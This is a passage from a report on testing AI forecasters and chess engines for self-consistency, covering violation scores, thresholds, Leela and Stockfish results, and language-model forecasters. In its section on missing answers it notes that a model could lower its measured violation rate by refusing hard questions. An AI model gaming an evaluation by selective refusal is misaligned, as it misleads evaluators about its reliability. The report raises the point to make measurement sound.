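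An evaluator may want to know about the outlying answers that a median hides. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes overlooked the word "not" and gave the probability of the opposite event. If it does this in one of three answers, the median hides the mistake, but a person who asks once has a one-in-three chance of getting it. Fluri and colleagues argue that random inconsistency should count as a failure when the stakes are high, because highly random answers are unreliable whatever their cause.

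The same reasoning applies to ranges. Suppose a model predicts that the 100 m record will be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025, and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. The upper end of the range has risen, which makes no sense for a record that can only fall, even though you could pick a number from each range so that the record improves.

Paleka and colleagues are more lenient about small differences. They say researchers shouldn't discard an election model just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

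Combining a model's answers from several runs before scoring them can remove random inconsistency that scoring each run separately would count. Suppose a model gives an event and its negation the probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 on one run, 0.5 and 0.4 on another, and 0.5 and 0.5 on a third. The medians are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, so the error is 0. Scoring each run first gives errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.067. Andrews and Sarkar ran every set of questions five times for their main model, scored each run, and averaged the five scores. Reporting both numbers shows how inconsistent the model typically is on a single run and how much of that inconsistency would be removed by combining answers from repeated runs.

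### The 2023 scores and their common threshold

Fluri and colleagues gave each check its own violation score between 0 and 1, and called any score above 0.2 a strong violation. That threshold means quite different things for different checks.

| Check | Violation score | What a score of 0.2 means |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance between F(*A*) + F(not *A*) and 1 | The sum is 0.8 or 1.2 |
| Paraphrase | Highest forecast minus lowest forecast | The forecasts differ by 20 percentage points |
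| Bayes' rule | Square root of the difference between F(*A* given *B*) × F(*B*) and F(*B* given *A*) × F(*A*) | The products differ by 0.04 |
| Monotonicity | (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the expected order | The rank correlation is 0.6 |

The square root makes the Bayes check stricter for events of middling probability. If a model gives 0.5 to *A*, to *B* and to *A* given *B*, it should also give 0.5 to *B* given *A*. If it gives 0.58 instead, the two products are 0.25 and 0.29, and the square root of their difference is 0.2, which is the threshold. An error of 8 percentage points in one forecast is therefore enough to reach the threshold, compared with 20 points in the negation check. GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8% of Bayes sets and 10.9% of negation pairs, and some of that gap may come from this difference in scoring.

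The Bayes check is very lenient for rare events. If the model gives both *A* and *B* a probability of 0.03, neither product can exceed 0.03, so the score cannot exceed 0.17. The model could give *A* a probability of 1 given *B*, and *B* a probability of 0 given *A*, and the violation would still not count as strong.

The monotonicity score uses only the order of the forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts the total number of people who will have climbed Everest by five successive dates as 10,000, 12,000, 11,999, 14,000 and 16,000. One neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.05. If the third number were 10,001, the order and the score would be the same, although the impossible fall would be 1,999 people instead of one. Even if the three middle forecasts were in reverse order, the score would only just reach 0.2.

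Ties cause another problem. A record may stand for years, so a model can correctly predict the same time for several dates. The usual formula for rank correlation gives tied values their average rank. As a result, a forecast of 9.58 seconds for the first four dates and 9.55 for the last gets a violation score of about 0.15, worse than either Everest series, even though it breaks no rule. The score therefore fails Paleka and colleagues' requirement that a violation score be zero exactly when the output relation holds.

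### Scoring by guaranteed profit

Paleka and colleagues object that the 2023 scores have no common unit and that most of them ignore how close a forecast is to 0 or 1. Their arbitrage score treats each forecast as the price of a bet and measures the profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those prices.

If the bookmaker never changed its prices, the trader could repeat a winning bet forever and make an infinite amount from any inconsistency. The scoring method therefore assumes that the bookmaker's price moves as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ receives ln *p*′ − ln *p* dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. A negative amount is a loss. The trader chooses new prices for all the questions in a set to make the worst-case total as large as possible, and that total is the score.

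For several checks, the calculation reduces to comparing two numbers *a* and *b* that should be equal:

Arbitrage score = −2 ln(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))).

For paraphrases, *a* and *b* are the two forecasts. For negation, *a* is F(*A*) and *b* is 1 − F(not *A*), the probability of *A* that the second forecast implies. For the conditional check, *a* is F(*A*) × F(*B* given *A*) and *b* is F(*A* and *B*). A forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.069 on the conditional check, because *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.5. Most other checks need a numerical solution.

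If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the second forecast implies 0.4 for the event, so *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and the score is about 0.010. The trader moves the price of the event to about 0.45 and the price of its negation to about 0.55, and makes about one cent whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the trader loses 10.65 cents on the first bet and wins 11.66 cents on the second. If it does not, the trader wins 9.62 cents on the first and loses 8.61 cents on the second.

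Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of one by 0.1, but their score is about 0.057, more than five times as high. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, while the second implies only 1%. Someone insuring against that outcome would care far more about this disagreement than about one between 40% and 50%.

The drawback is that the score has no upper limit. A model that gives 100% to both an event and its negation gets an infinite score, and one such pair makes the average infinite too. Evaluators can avoid this by limiting forecasts to between just above 0% and just below 100%, but the limits they choose then affect the result.

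The frequentist score compares the model with an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, and more so near 50% than near 0 or 1. For negation, the score is

|F(*A*) + F(not *A*) − 1| / √(F(*A*)(1 − F(*A*)) + F(not *A*)(1 − F(not *A*)) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold at 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. They chose 400 to make this threshold agree with their arbitrage threshold in simple cases. Because 400 is not based on how much any real model's answers vary, the threshold does not replace the repeated-question control.

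Andrews and Sarkar also score violations by guaranteed profit, but they keep prices fixed and cap the trader's total stake at one unit. In one example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of stock returns and 0.8167 to the combined range. The trader buys a third of a unit of each separate range and sells a third of a unit of the combined one. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps a third of the difference between 0.8167 and the separate probabilities' sum of 0.7833, or about 0.011. Changing each forecast by at most this amount is enough to make them all consistent, and no smaller limit would work.

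The method searches for a guaranteed profit across all the questions at once, so it can find contradictions that nobody wrote a check for. Adding questions can raise the score but never lower it, so comparing models on question sets of different sizes is unfair.

### Choosing a threshold

The four scores disagree about the two negation pairs.

| Score | Forecasts 0.5 and 0.6 | Forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 | Threshold |
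|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Paleka and colleagues, arbitrage | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.01 |
| Paleka and colleagues, frequentist | 0.143 | 0.303 | 0.129 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 0.05 | 0.05 | None fixed |

Both pairs are violations by the later standard, though neither is a strong violation by the 2023 one. Paleka and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.01 to correspond to a forecaster that gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

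A threshold should at least exceed the error that rounding can cause. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tended to answer in multiples of 5%, which can produce an error of up to 0.05 in some checks. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could contribute at most 0.00005 to their score. The choice of threshold above that minimum still matters a great deal. Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Its score was at least 0.001 in 48 of them, at least 0.005 in 15 and at least 0.01 in 6.

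Averaging the scores avoids the need for a threshold, but the result still depends on which score is used. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small language model trained to forecast. On the same questions, training reduced the model's average arbitrage score by 15% but its average frequentist score by only 4%. Both scores got worse on the negation check.

Soft checks need a different kind of threshold, because correct answers sometimes break the relation too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) compares a model's violation rate with the rate in a set of known facts. If the facts break a rule 1% of the time and the model's predictions break it 3% of the time, the score is 3. The comparison also exposes bad rules. The paper deliberately includes the rule that if Ben is Alex's son, Alex must be Ben's father. The known facts contradicted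 this rule in 46.7% of the cases where they were sufficient to test it, because Alex may be Ben's mother.

### Counting missing answers

A model may refuse a question or reply without a usable number. Fluri and colleagues dropped such replies and took the median of the rest, which does little harm when few replies are dropped. The problem is greater when a whole set lacks an answer, as when some language models left pairs of chess positions unanswered.

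Suppose a model answers both questions in 60 of 100 pairs and breaks the relation in 10 of them. Its violation rate is 17% among the complete pairs. Over all 100 pairs, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on what the model would have said in the other 40. If it skips the questions it finds hardest, the 17% is probably too low, and a model could lower its violation rate by refusing more often.

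Larger sets of questions are more likely to be missing an answer. If a model fails to answer a random 10% of questions, 81% of pairs will be complete, but only 66% of four-question sets will be. An evaluator should therefore report the number of incomplete sets for each check.

A refusal can be inconsistent, for example when a model answers a question but refuses its paraphrase. In the bail test, Fluri and colleagues counted "undecided" as an answer between yes and no. At temperature zero they found violations for 78 of 1,560 suspects. Only 10 of these were direct switches between yes and no, so they would have missed most of the violations if they had discarded every "undecided".

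## Chess engines tested on equivalent positions

Fluri and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero on 600,000 positions with settings that removed almost all randomness, so chance does not explain any difference in the scores Leela gives two equivalent boards.

### What an engine's evaluation is

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result between −1 and 1. It learns to produce both outputs from games the program plays against itself. Training moves the estimate for each position towards the result of the game in which the position occurred.

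A tree search then refines the estimate. It follows possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have scored well so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the search adds this estimate to the running average for every move that led to it. Each position examined is called a node. An engine limited to one node relies on the network alone, while the score from a 400-node search draws on estimates from hundreds of possible future positions.

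Leela's evaluation of a position, *q*, is the average for its best move. Leela also estimates the probability of a draw, *d*, and the chance of winning follows from the two:

Pr(win) = (*q* + 1 − *d*)/2.

If *q* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5, the player to move has a 35% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing. A difference of 0.25 in *q* is large, because it could mean that 25 percentage points of probability have moved from a draw to a win.

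### Three exact relations and one approximate one

Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- **Forced move:** the player has only one legal move, and the engine scores the position before and after it.
- **Board transformation:** the engine scores a board without pawns or castling rights, then the same board rotated or reflected.
- **Side swap:** White and Black exchange set-ups, and the turn to move changes with them.
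- **Recommended move:** the engine scores a position before and after the move it considers best.

Leela always scores a position from the viewpoint of the player to move. After a forced or recommended move, it is the opponent's turn, so a score of 0.3 should become −0.3.

The first three relations are exact because a forced move leaves the player no choice, and every legal game from a transformed or swapped board corresponds move for move to a legal game from the original.

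The recommended-move check is less strict than the others because some drift in the score is unavoidable. The drift is about 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of half-moves remaining, so it is 0.025 when 40 remain. The score should also fall if the recommended move is bad. That fall still indicates an error, because the first score was the engine's estimate of what would happen if the player made that move.

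### How often Leela contradicted itself

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from master games. They chose middle-game positions because players have studied openings heavily and computers have solved many endgames. Each position had to occur after move 15 and contain at least ten pieces, and further conditions ensured that enough strong pieces remained.

Master games rarely produce boards without pawns, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random for the transformation check. Each side had the same four pieces, including its king. The researchers compared Leela's evaluation of each board with its evaluations of the board's rotations and reflections, and recorded the largest difference. Leela searched 400 nodes per evaluation by default.

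| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Side swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but the samples were big enough to include about 1,200 among the 200,000 random boards (0.6%) and about 40 among the master positions (0.01%). In one example from Fluri and colleagues, rotating or mirroring the position changed the estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points.

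In another example, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now checkmate. Usually a consistency check can't show which of two answers is wrong, but anyone can verify a checkmate by playing out the moves. The 68% was therefore wrong as an estimate for the rook move, though Black's position may still have been good if a better move was available.

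Some of the smaller differences probably come from how Leela's search averages the network's estimates. Before a forced move, Leela's score averages everything it explored after that move, including poor replies by the opponent. After the move, the score covers only the opponent's best reply. The two scores can differ slightly even if the network's estimates are good.

The rates for board transformations and side swaps are not directly comparable, because the transformation rate is based on the largest difference among a board and its seven transformed versions, while the side-swap rate is based on a single comparison. Those eight boards form 28 pairs, so taking the largest difference could raise the rate by a factor of 28 at most. Differences above 0.25 were about 60 times as common for transformations as for side swaps, so something else must contribute.

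The network's training is one possible explanation. The rules of Go treat all sides of the board alike, and DeepMind's earlier Go programs trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position. Silver and colleagues did not do this for chess, where pawns and castling break the symmetry. A network trained without such copies has to learn from separate examples that a rotated pawnless board has the same value as the original. Self-play also produces few pawnless boards with this many pieces, so the network has little training on them. The design helps with side swaps because programs of this type present the board to the network from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the two positions produce almost the same input.

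Computers have solved all positions with up to seven pieces, but the random boards have eight, so nobody can look up the right answers. An evaluator could repeat the test with three pieces a side, where the answers are known, and count how many of Leela's errors the check misses. This would measure how well the check detects errors, at least on simpler boards.

### More search helps, but slowly

To see how consistency changes as an engine gets stronger, Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search.

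| Nodes | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% |

Most of the large contradictions disappear within the first 400 nodes of search. Increasing search from one node to 400 cut differences above 0.25 by a factor of more than 50. A further eightfold increase, to 3,200 nodes, cut violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

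On a log-log plot, the violation rate falls almost in a straight line as the node count rises beyond the first node. If the trend from 400 to 3,200 nodes continued, cutting the rate of differences above 0.25 by 90% would take about 13 times as many nodes, and cutting the rate of differences above 0.05 by the same proportion would take nearly 80 times as many. The experiment covers only the recommended-move check, so the other three may improve at different speeds.

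### Was the tested engine superhuman?

A chess player who read the paper objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman when it searches only 400 nodes. Competitive engines search far more positions. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 a second in its matches, so it would have searched 400 in a two-hundredth of a second. The critic ran a similar version of Leela on one of the paper's mirrored positions, and it found a clearly winning rook move on both boards after searching about 12,000 nodes, which takes a few seconds on a home computer. The critic estimated that, at the paper's settings, Leela played somewhere between the level of a strong amateur and that of a grandmaster.

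The authors replied with estimates of Leela's Elo rating. Elo is a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni (2021) put Leela above 2,200 with one node and at around 3,000 with 100 nodes, enough to beat any human. Meloni started from an old engine, Fruit, rated 2,830 on a list calibrated through games between computers and people. Matches between engines then extended the scale upwards. The authors added that several Leela contributors thought recent versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes.

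After a private exchange with one of the authors, the critic partly retracted the objection. The critic accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman when searching hundreds of nodes, but still doubted that it was superhuman with a single node.

Later evidence supports this revised position. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included Leela at exactly 400 nodes, though with a different network. Leela finished 559 Elo points ahead of a program that had reached grandmaster level against people in blitz, a fast form of chess. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 96%. By contrast, a bot that used only Leela's move probabilities, with no search, reached ratings above 2,600 on the website Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes this level as clearly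 below the best human players.

The one-node results therefore do not describe a superhuman model, but the main results at 400 nodes almost certainly do. The critic's experiment still matters to anyone who uses an engine, because it suggests that a few more seconds of search can fix some of the published failures. Leela made these errors at a particular setting and will make fewer at a stronger one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a computer rating list put Leela at 3,444 with much longer thinking time, far above the strength at which Fluri and colleagues tested it.

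### Searching for failures with a genetic algorithm

As violations become rarer, testing random positions becomes an expensive way to find them. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried adversarial search, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next positions. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting, combining and altering them:

1. Generate 1,000 random pawnless boards.
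2. Have Leela score each board and the same board after a half-turn. The difference is the board's fitness.
3. Select boards with high fitness by repeatedly comparing small groups and keeping the best.
4. Pair the selected boards and exchange some of their pieces. For example, the two knights on one board might change places with the two bishops on another, so both sides still have equal forces.
5. Make a random change to each board, such as moving a piece, rotating the board or giving the other player the move.
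6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 generations, then restart with new random boards until the search has analysed 50,000 positions.

The algorithm uses only Leela's scores, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Fluri and colleagues ran it three times with Leela at 1,600 nodes and compared it with a random search of the same size.

| Difference above | Random search | Genetic, run 1 | Genetic, run 2 | Genetic, run 3 |
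|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The first run found nine times as many differences above 0.75 as the random search, and the second run found even more. It also found a difference above 1, larger than any from random search. But the random search found only about five boards above 0.75, so the ratio is very uncertain.

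The genetic search found fewer small differences than the random search, perhaps partly because it compared each board only with its 180-degree rotation. If the random search took the largest difference across all rotations and reflections, as the main test did, it had more chances to find a small difference.

The genetic algorithm is better than the random search at finding the worst cases, but its rates don't estimate how often Leela fails. The algorithm deliberately returns to areas where it has already found trouble, and some of its boards may differ by only one piece or one move, so a hundred violations could be variations on a few weaknesses. The random search is better for estimating a rate.

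### Stockfish, and why consistency is not strength

Stockfish is the other leading open-source engine. Fluri and colleagues tested version 15.1, which could evaluate positions in two ways. Its classical evaluation adds up features that human experts designed, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Its neural evaluation uses a small network built for speed. With either method, Stockfish searches far more positions than Leela and spends much less time on each.

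To match the engines' strength, the researchers first varied Stockfish's node count until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes. The neural version of Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes and the classical version about 4.1 million. The researchers then ran the classical version with only 81,000 nodes, which made it much weaker than the neural version. The table shows how often each version's scores differed by more than 0.25.

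| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 4.1 million nodes | Classical, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Side swap | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformation | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal playing strength, the classical version was more consistent than the neural version on all four checks at this threshold. It did worse only on small differences after forced moves, where 15.6% of its scores differed by more than 0.05, compared with 11.1% for the neural version. When both versions searched the same number of nodes, the classical version was only slightly more consistent on recommended moves and side swaps, and the neural version was more consistent on the other two checks.

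Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function. The first two rows fit this interpretation, but the last row is evidence against it, because the two versions searched equally and the classical one had more than three times as many violations.

The comparison does show that an engine's consistency does not always match its strength. Two versions that scored about equally against Leela had violation rates that differed about threefold on three of the checks. With equal nodes, the neural version would win a large majority of games against the classical one, yet it was slightly less consistent on recommended moves and side swaps. Like the forecaster that always answers 50%, an engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four checks, even though its scores would give no basis for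 choosing a move.

These percentages can't be used to rank Stockfish against Leela. Stockfish reports its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted to Leela's scale. But Stockfish gives a score of 1 or −1 when a win or loss is likely enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. This stretches the differences between Stockfish's scores. Researchers also disagree about whether Stockfish's discrepancies are faults. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) traces most of those at shallow depth to the order in which Stockfish examines moves.

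### Language models as chess evaluators

Hu, Cao and colleagues applied similar checks to six language models in *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised. The models were not superhuman at chess, and the researchers used Stockfish as a reference. Each model received a position in a standard text notation that lists the pieces row by row, and returned a score in centipawns from White's viewpoint.

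The hardest check was rotating a pawnless board by 180 degrees. Hu and colleagues counted a pair of positions as consistent if their scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Even by this generous standard, the best model was consistent on only 10.6% of 500 pairs, and the worst on 1.6%.

The average difference was a misleading measure of these failures because Hu and colleagues could calculate it only for pairs in which a model gave two ordinary scores. That excluded any pair with a missing answer or a score above 10,000 centipawns, which amounts to claiming a forced checkmate.

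| Model | Average difference, in centipawns | Pairs in the average, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 50 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 |

GPT-5.1 has by far the largest average difference, mainly because it answered more often. Its scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of its 366 pairs, leaving 14 consistent pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average is less than half as large, but it had only 8 consistent pairs. It claimed a checkmate on at least one board in 258 pairs, so most of its failures were left out of the average. Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly failed by leaving a board unscored. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the outcome of every pair alongside any average.

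Many of the errors seem to come from misreading the board. Across the six models, 1,324 answers called a rotated position illegal or impossible, although all the positions were legal. In 818 of these, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king. The rotation usually puts White's king where Black's normally stands, which may be rare in the game records the models trained on. The models did much better when the same position appeared once in chess notation and once as an English description, with consistent answers on 54.2% to 97.4% of those pairs.

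The rotation check was inexact for 223 of the 500 pairs because the original board had castling rights that the rotated board lacked. Hu and colleagues kept such a pair only if Stockfish scored the two boards within 80 centipawns of each other, well below the 300-centipawn difference that counted as a failure. These pairs can't explain the low consistency. The best model was consistent on 53 pairs, and even if all of them were among the 277 exact ones, it would have been consistent on only 19% of those.

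Side swaps also caused errors. Stockfish scored one position at −447 centipawns, an advantage for Black. The swap should have given White the advantage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −450 both before and after it. Its first answer was close to Stockfish's, so a test that checked only the original position against an answer key would have marked it correct.

With rotation excluded, the models that agreed most with Stockfish were also the most consistent. The two rankings differed only in the order of the top two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. This does not contradict the Stockfish experiment, because consistency and accuracy can rise together across a group of models without one guaranteeing the other. They also rose together among the forecasters studied by Paleka and colleagues.

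The models' answers date from late November 2025, and five of the six models gave them without reasoning first. Newer models may do much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason before answering, but it was one of the two least consistent models on the other transformations. It differs from the rest in too many ways to show whether reasoning helps. Finding out would require testing one model with reasoning on and off. Each model evaluated each board only once, so some of the smaller differences may be random variation.

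## Forecasts tested against the rules of probability

In 2023, forecasting was only a stand-in for a superhuman task. Fluri and colleagues described the language models of the time as fairly poor forecasters, so a skilled person could have given better answers to many of the questions. Language models have since almost caught up with skilled forecasters.

### How good AI forecasters have become

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

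People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer edition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

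This success may not extend to every kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the same institute had found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI forecasters were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

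AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters, but not clearly better. The difference hardly matters to most users, because they have no professional forecaster to consult.

### The four checks of 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on four relations.

| Check | Sets | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | Will anyone who has been frozen for more than a year be revived or emulated before 2200? Will no such person be? |
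| Paraphrase | 104 | Will Cavendish bananas' share of world banana exports fall below 50% by 2035? (four wordings) |
| Monotonicity | 50 | How many new medicines will the US drug regulator approve by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040? |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | Will the Republicans win the 2024 US presidential election? Will they win the popular vote? How likely is each if the other happens? |

It is easy to see how the answers should be related in the first three checks. It is harder in the Bayes check because that check multiplies forecasts. The two events in its example differ because state results decide the presidency, so a candidate can win with fewer votes nationwide than the opponent.

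Fluri and colleagues do not print the models' answers to this set. Suppose a model gives these:

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Will the Republicans win the presidency? | 50% |
| Will they win the popular vote? | 40% |
| If they win the presidency, will they also win the popular vote? | 60% |
| If they win the popular vote, will they also win the presidency? | 90% |

Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but the first and third imply a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 chance of winning both, while the second and fourth imply 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The violation score is the square root of the difference, √0.06 ≈ 0.24. This is a strong violation, and about average for GPT-4.

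Changing any one of the four answers would remove the contradiction. The first could rise to 60%, the second could fall to 33%, the third could rise to 72%, or the fourth could fall to 75%.

### How GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did

Fluri and colleagues told the models to consider several views before giving a single number, and showed them a worked example about whether China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030. The table gives the share of sets with a strong violation (a score above 0.2) at temperature zero.

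| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was clearly more consistent on the first three checks. Much of its improvement on negation came from reading the questions more accurately. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes misread negated questions, and sometimes reasoned correctly but then gave the probability of the wrong event. If it put an event at 10% and then gave 10% for the negation too, the two answers summed to 0.2 instead of 1, and the score was 0.8. The check didn't detect this mistake when the event's probability was near 50%. GPT-4 handled negation correctly on these questions, so its remaining violations had other causes.

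Some of GPT-4's monotonicity failures were hard to attribute to chance. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 a sample of these questions six times each and looked at the spread of answers for each year. For some of them, no choice of values within those spreads made the forecasts monotonic.

The Bayes results show little progress from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 35 of 51 sets and GPT-4 in 30, a difference that could easily be chance. At temperature 0.5 the order reversed, with strong violations in 64.7% of sets for GPT-3.5-turbo and 74.5% for GPT-4.

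Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks may keep exposing errors even in much better models. Their own evidence for this is weak because the Bayes score is stricter than the others for events of moderate probability. The later finding that AI systems did worse on conditional questions fits the suggestion better, since two of the four questions in every Bayes set are conditional.

### Ten checks on the models of 2024

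Paleka and colleagues ran their ten checks on eight models:

- GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic
- three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1

Each forecaster except o1-preview answered 5,000 sets of questions, with 200 per check from forecasting sites and 300 per check from news articles. Because o1-preview was so expensive to run, it answered only 50 sets per check.

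Paleka and colleagues give full results for o1-mini, which they describe as one of the best reasoning models available at the time. The table shows how often the model's arbitrage score reached 0.01, which is the score for assigning a probability of 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
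| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

A model that could work through difficult mathematics failed the simplest check, negation, on more than half of the pairs. Its average negation score on the forecasting-site questions was 0.07, which is the score a model gets for giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 75%. Many of the failures were therefore probably well above the threshold, although a few extreme pairs could have raised the average, since the arbitrage score has no upper limit.

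GPT-4 had strong negation violations in 10.9% of pairs, but the 2023 threshold was much more lenient, so these rates do not mean that o1-mini was less consistent.

The table gives little evidence that complex checks catch more errors. On the forecasting-site questions, o1-mini failed the chained conditional check, which multiplies three forecasts, about half as often as the negation check. On the news questions, the two failure rates were almost equal.

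The wording of the questions may matter more than their complexity. The "and" and "or" checks each allow a range of answers, and the two ranges are equally wide for any given forecasts of *A* and *B*. If the forecasts are 30% and 40%, for example, "*A* and *B*" can be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and "*A* or *B*" anywhere from 40% to 70%. Yet o1-mini failed the "or" check twice as often as the "and" check. The other two checks with an "*A* or *B*" question, "and-or" and "but", also had high failure rates. Either the model handled such questions badly or GPT-4o, which wrote them, did not always word them clearly. An evaluator could find out which by reading a sample of the failures.

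### A benchmark that resolves in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets built from their 900 questions about events up to 2028. Evaluators can use the sets to compare models from different years on the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes.

If evaluators keep the forecasts that models made in 2024, 2025 and 2026, they can check after 2028 whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate over several years. Paleka and colleagues measured this correlation only on questions that resolved within a few months. Until the longer-term outcomes are known, two things could distort comparisons between models: newer models have more information about events since 2024, and developers may have trained on the questions, which are public.

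### A 2026 forecaster with web search

The models of 2023 had to rely on what they had learned in training. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, make forecasts with a web search tool that returned only news articles published before each question appeared. They mainly wanted to train a second model to reconcile conflicting forecasts, but they first measured how inconsistent the original forecasts were.

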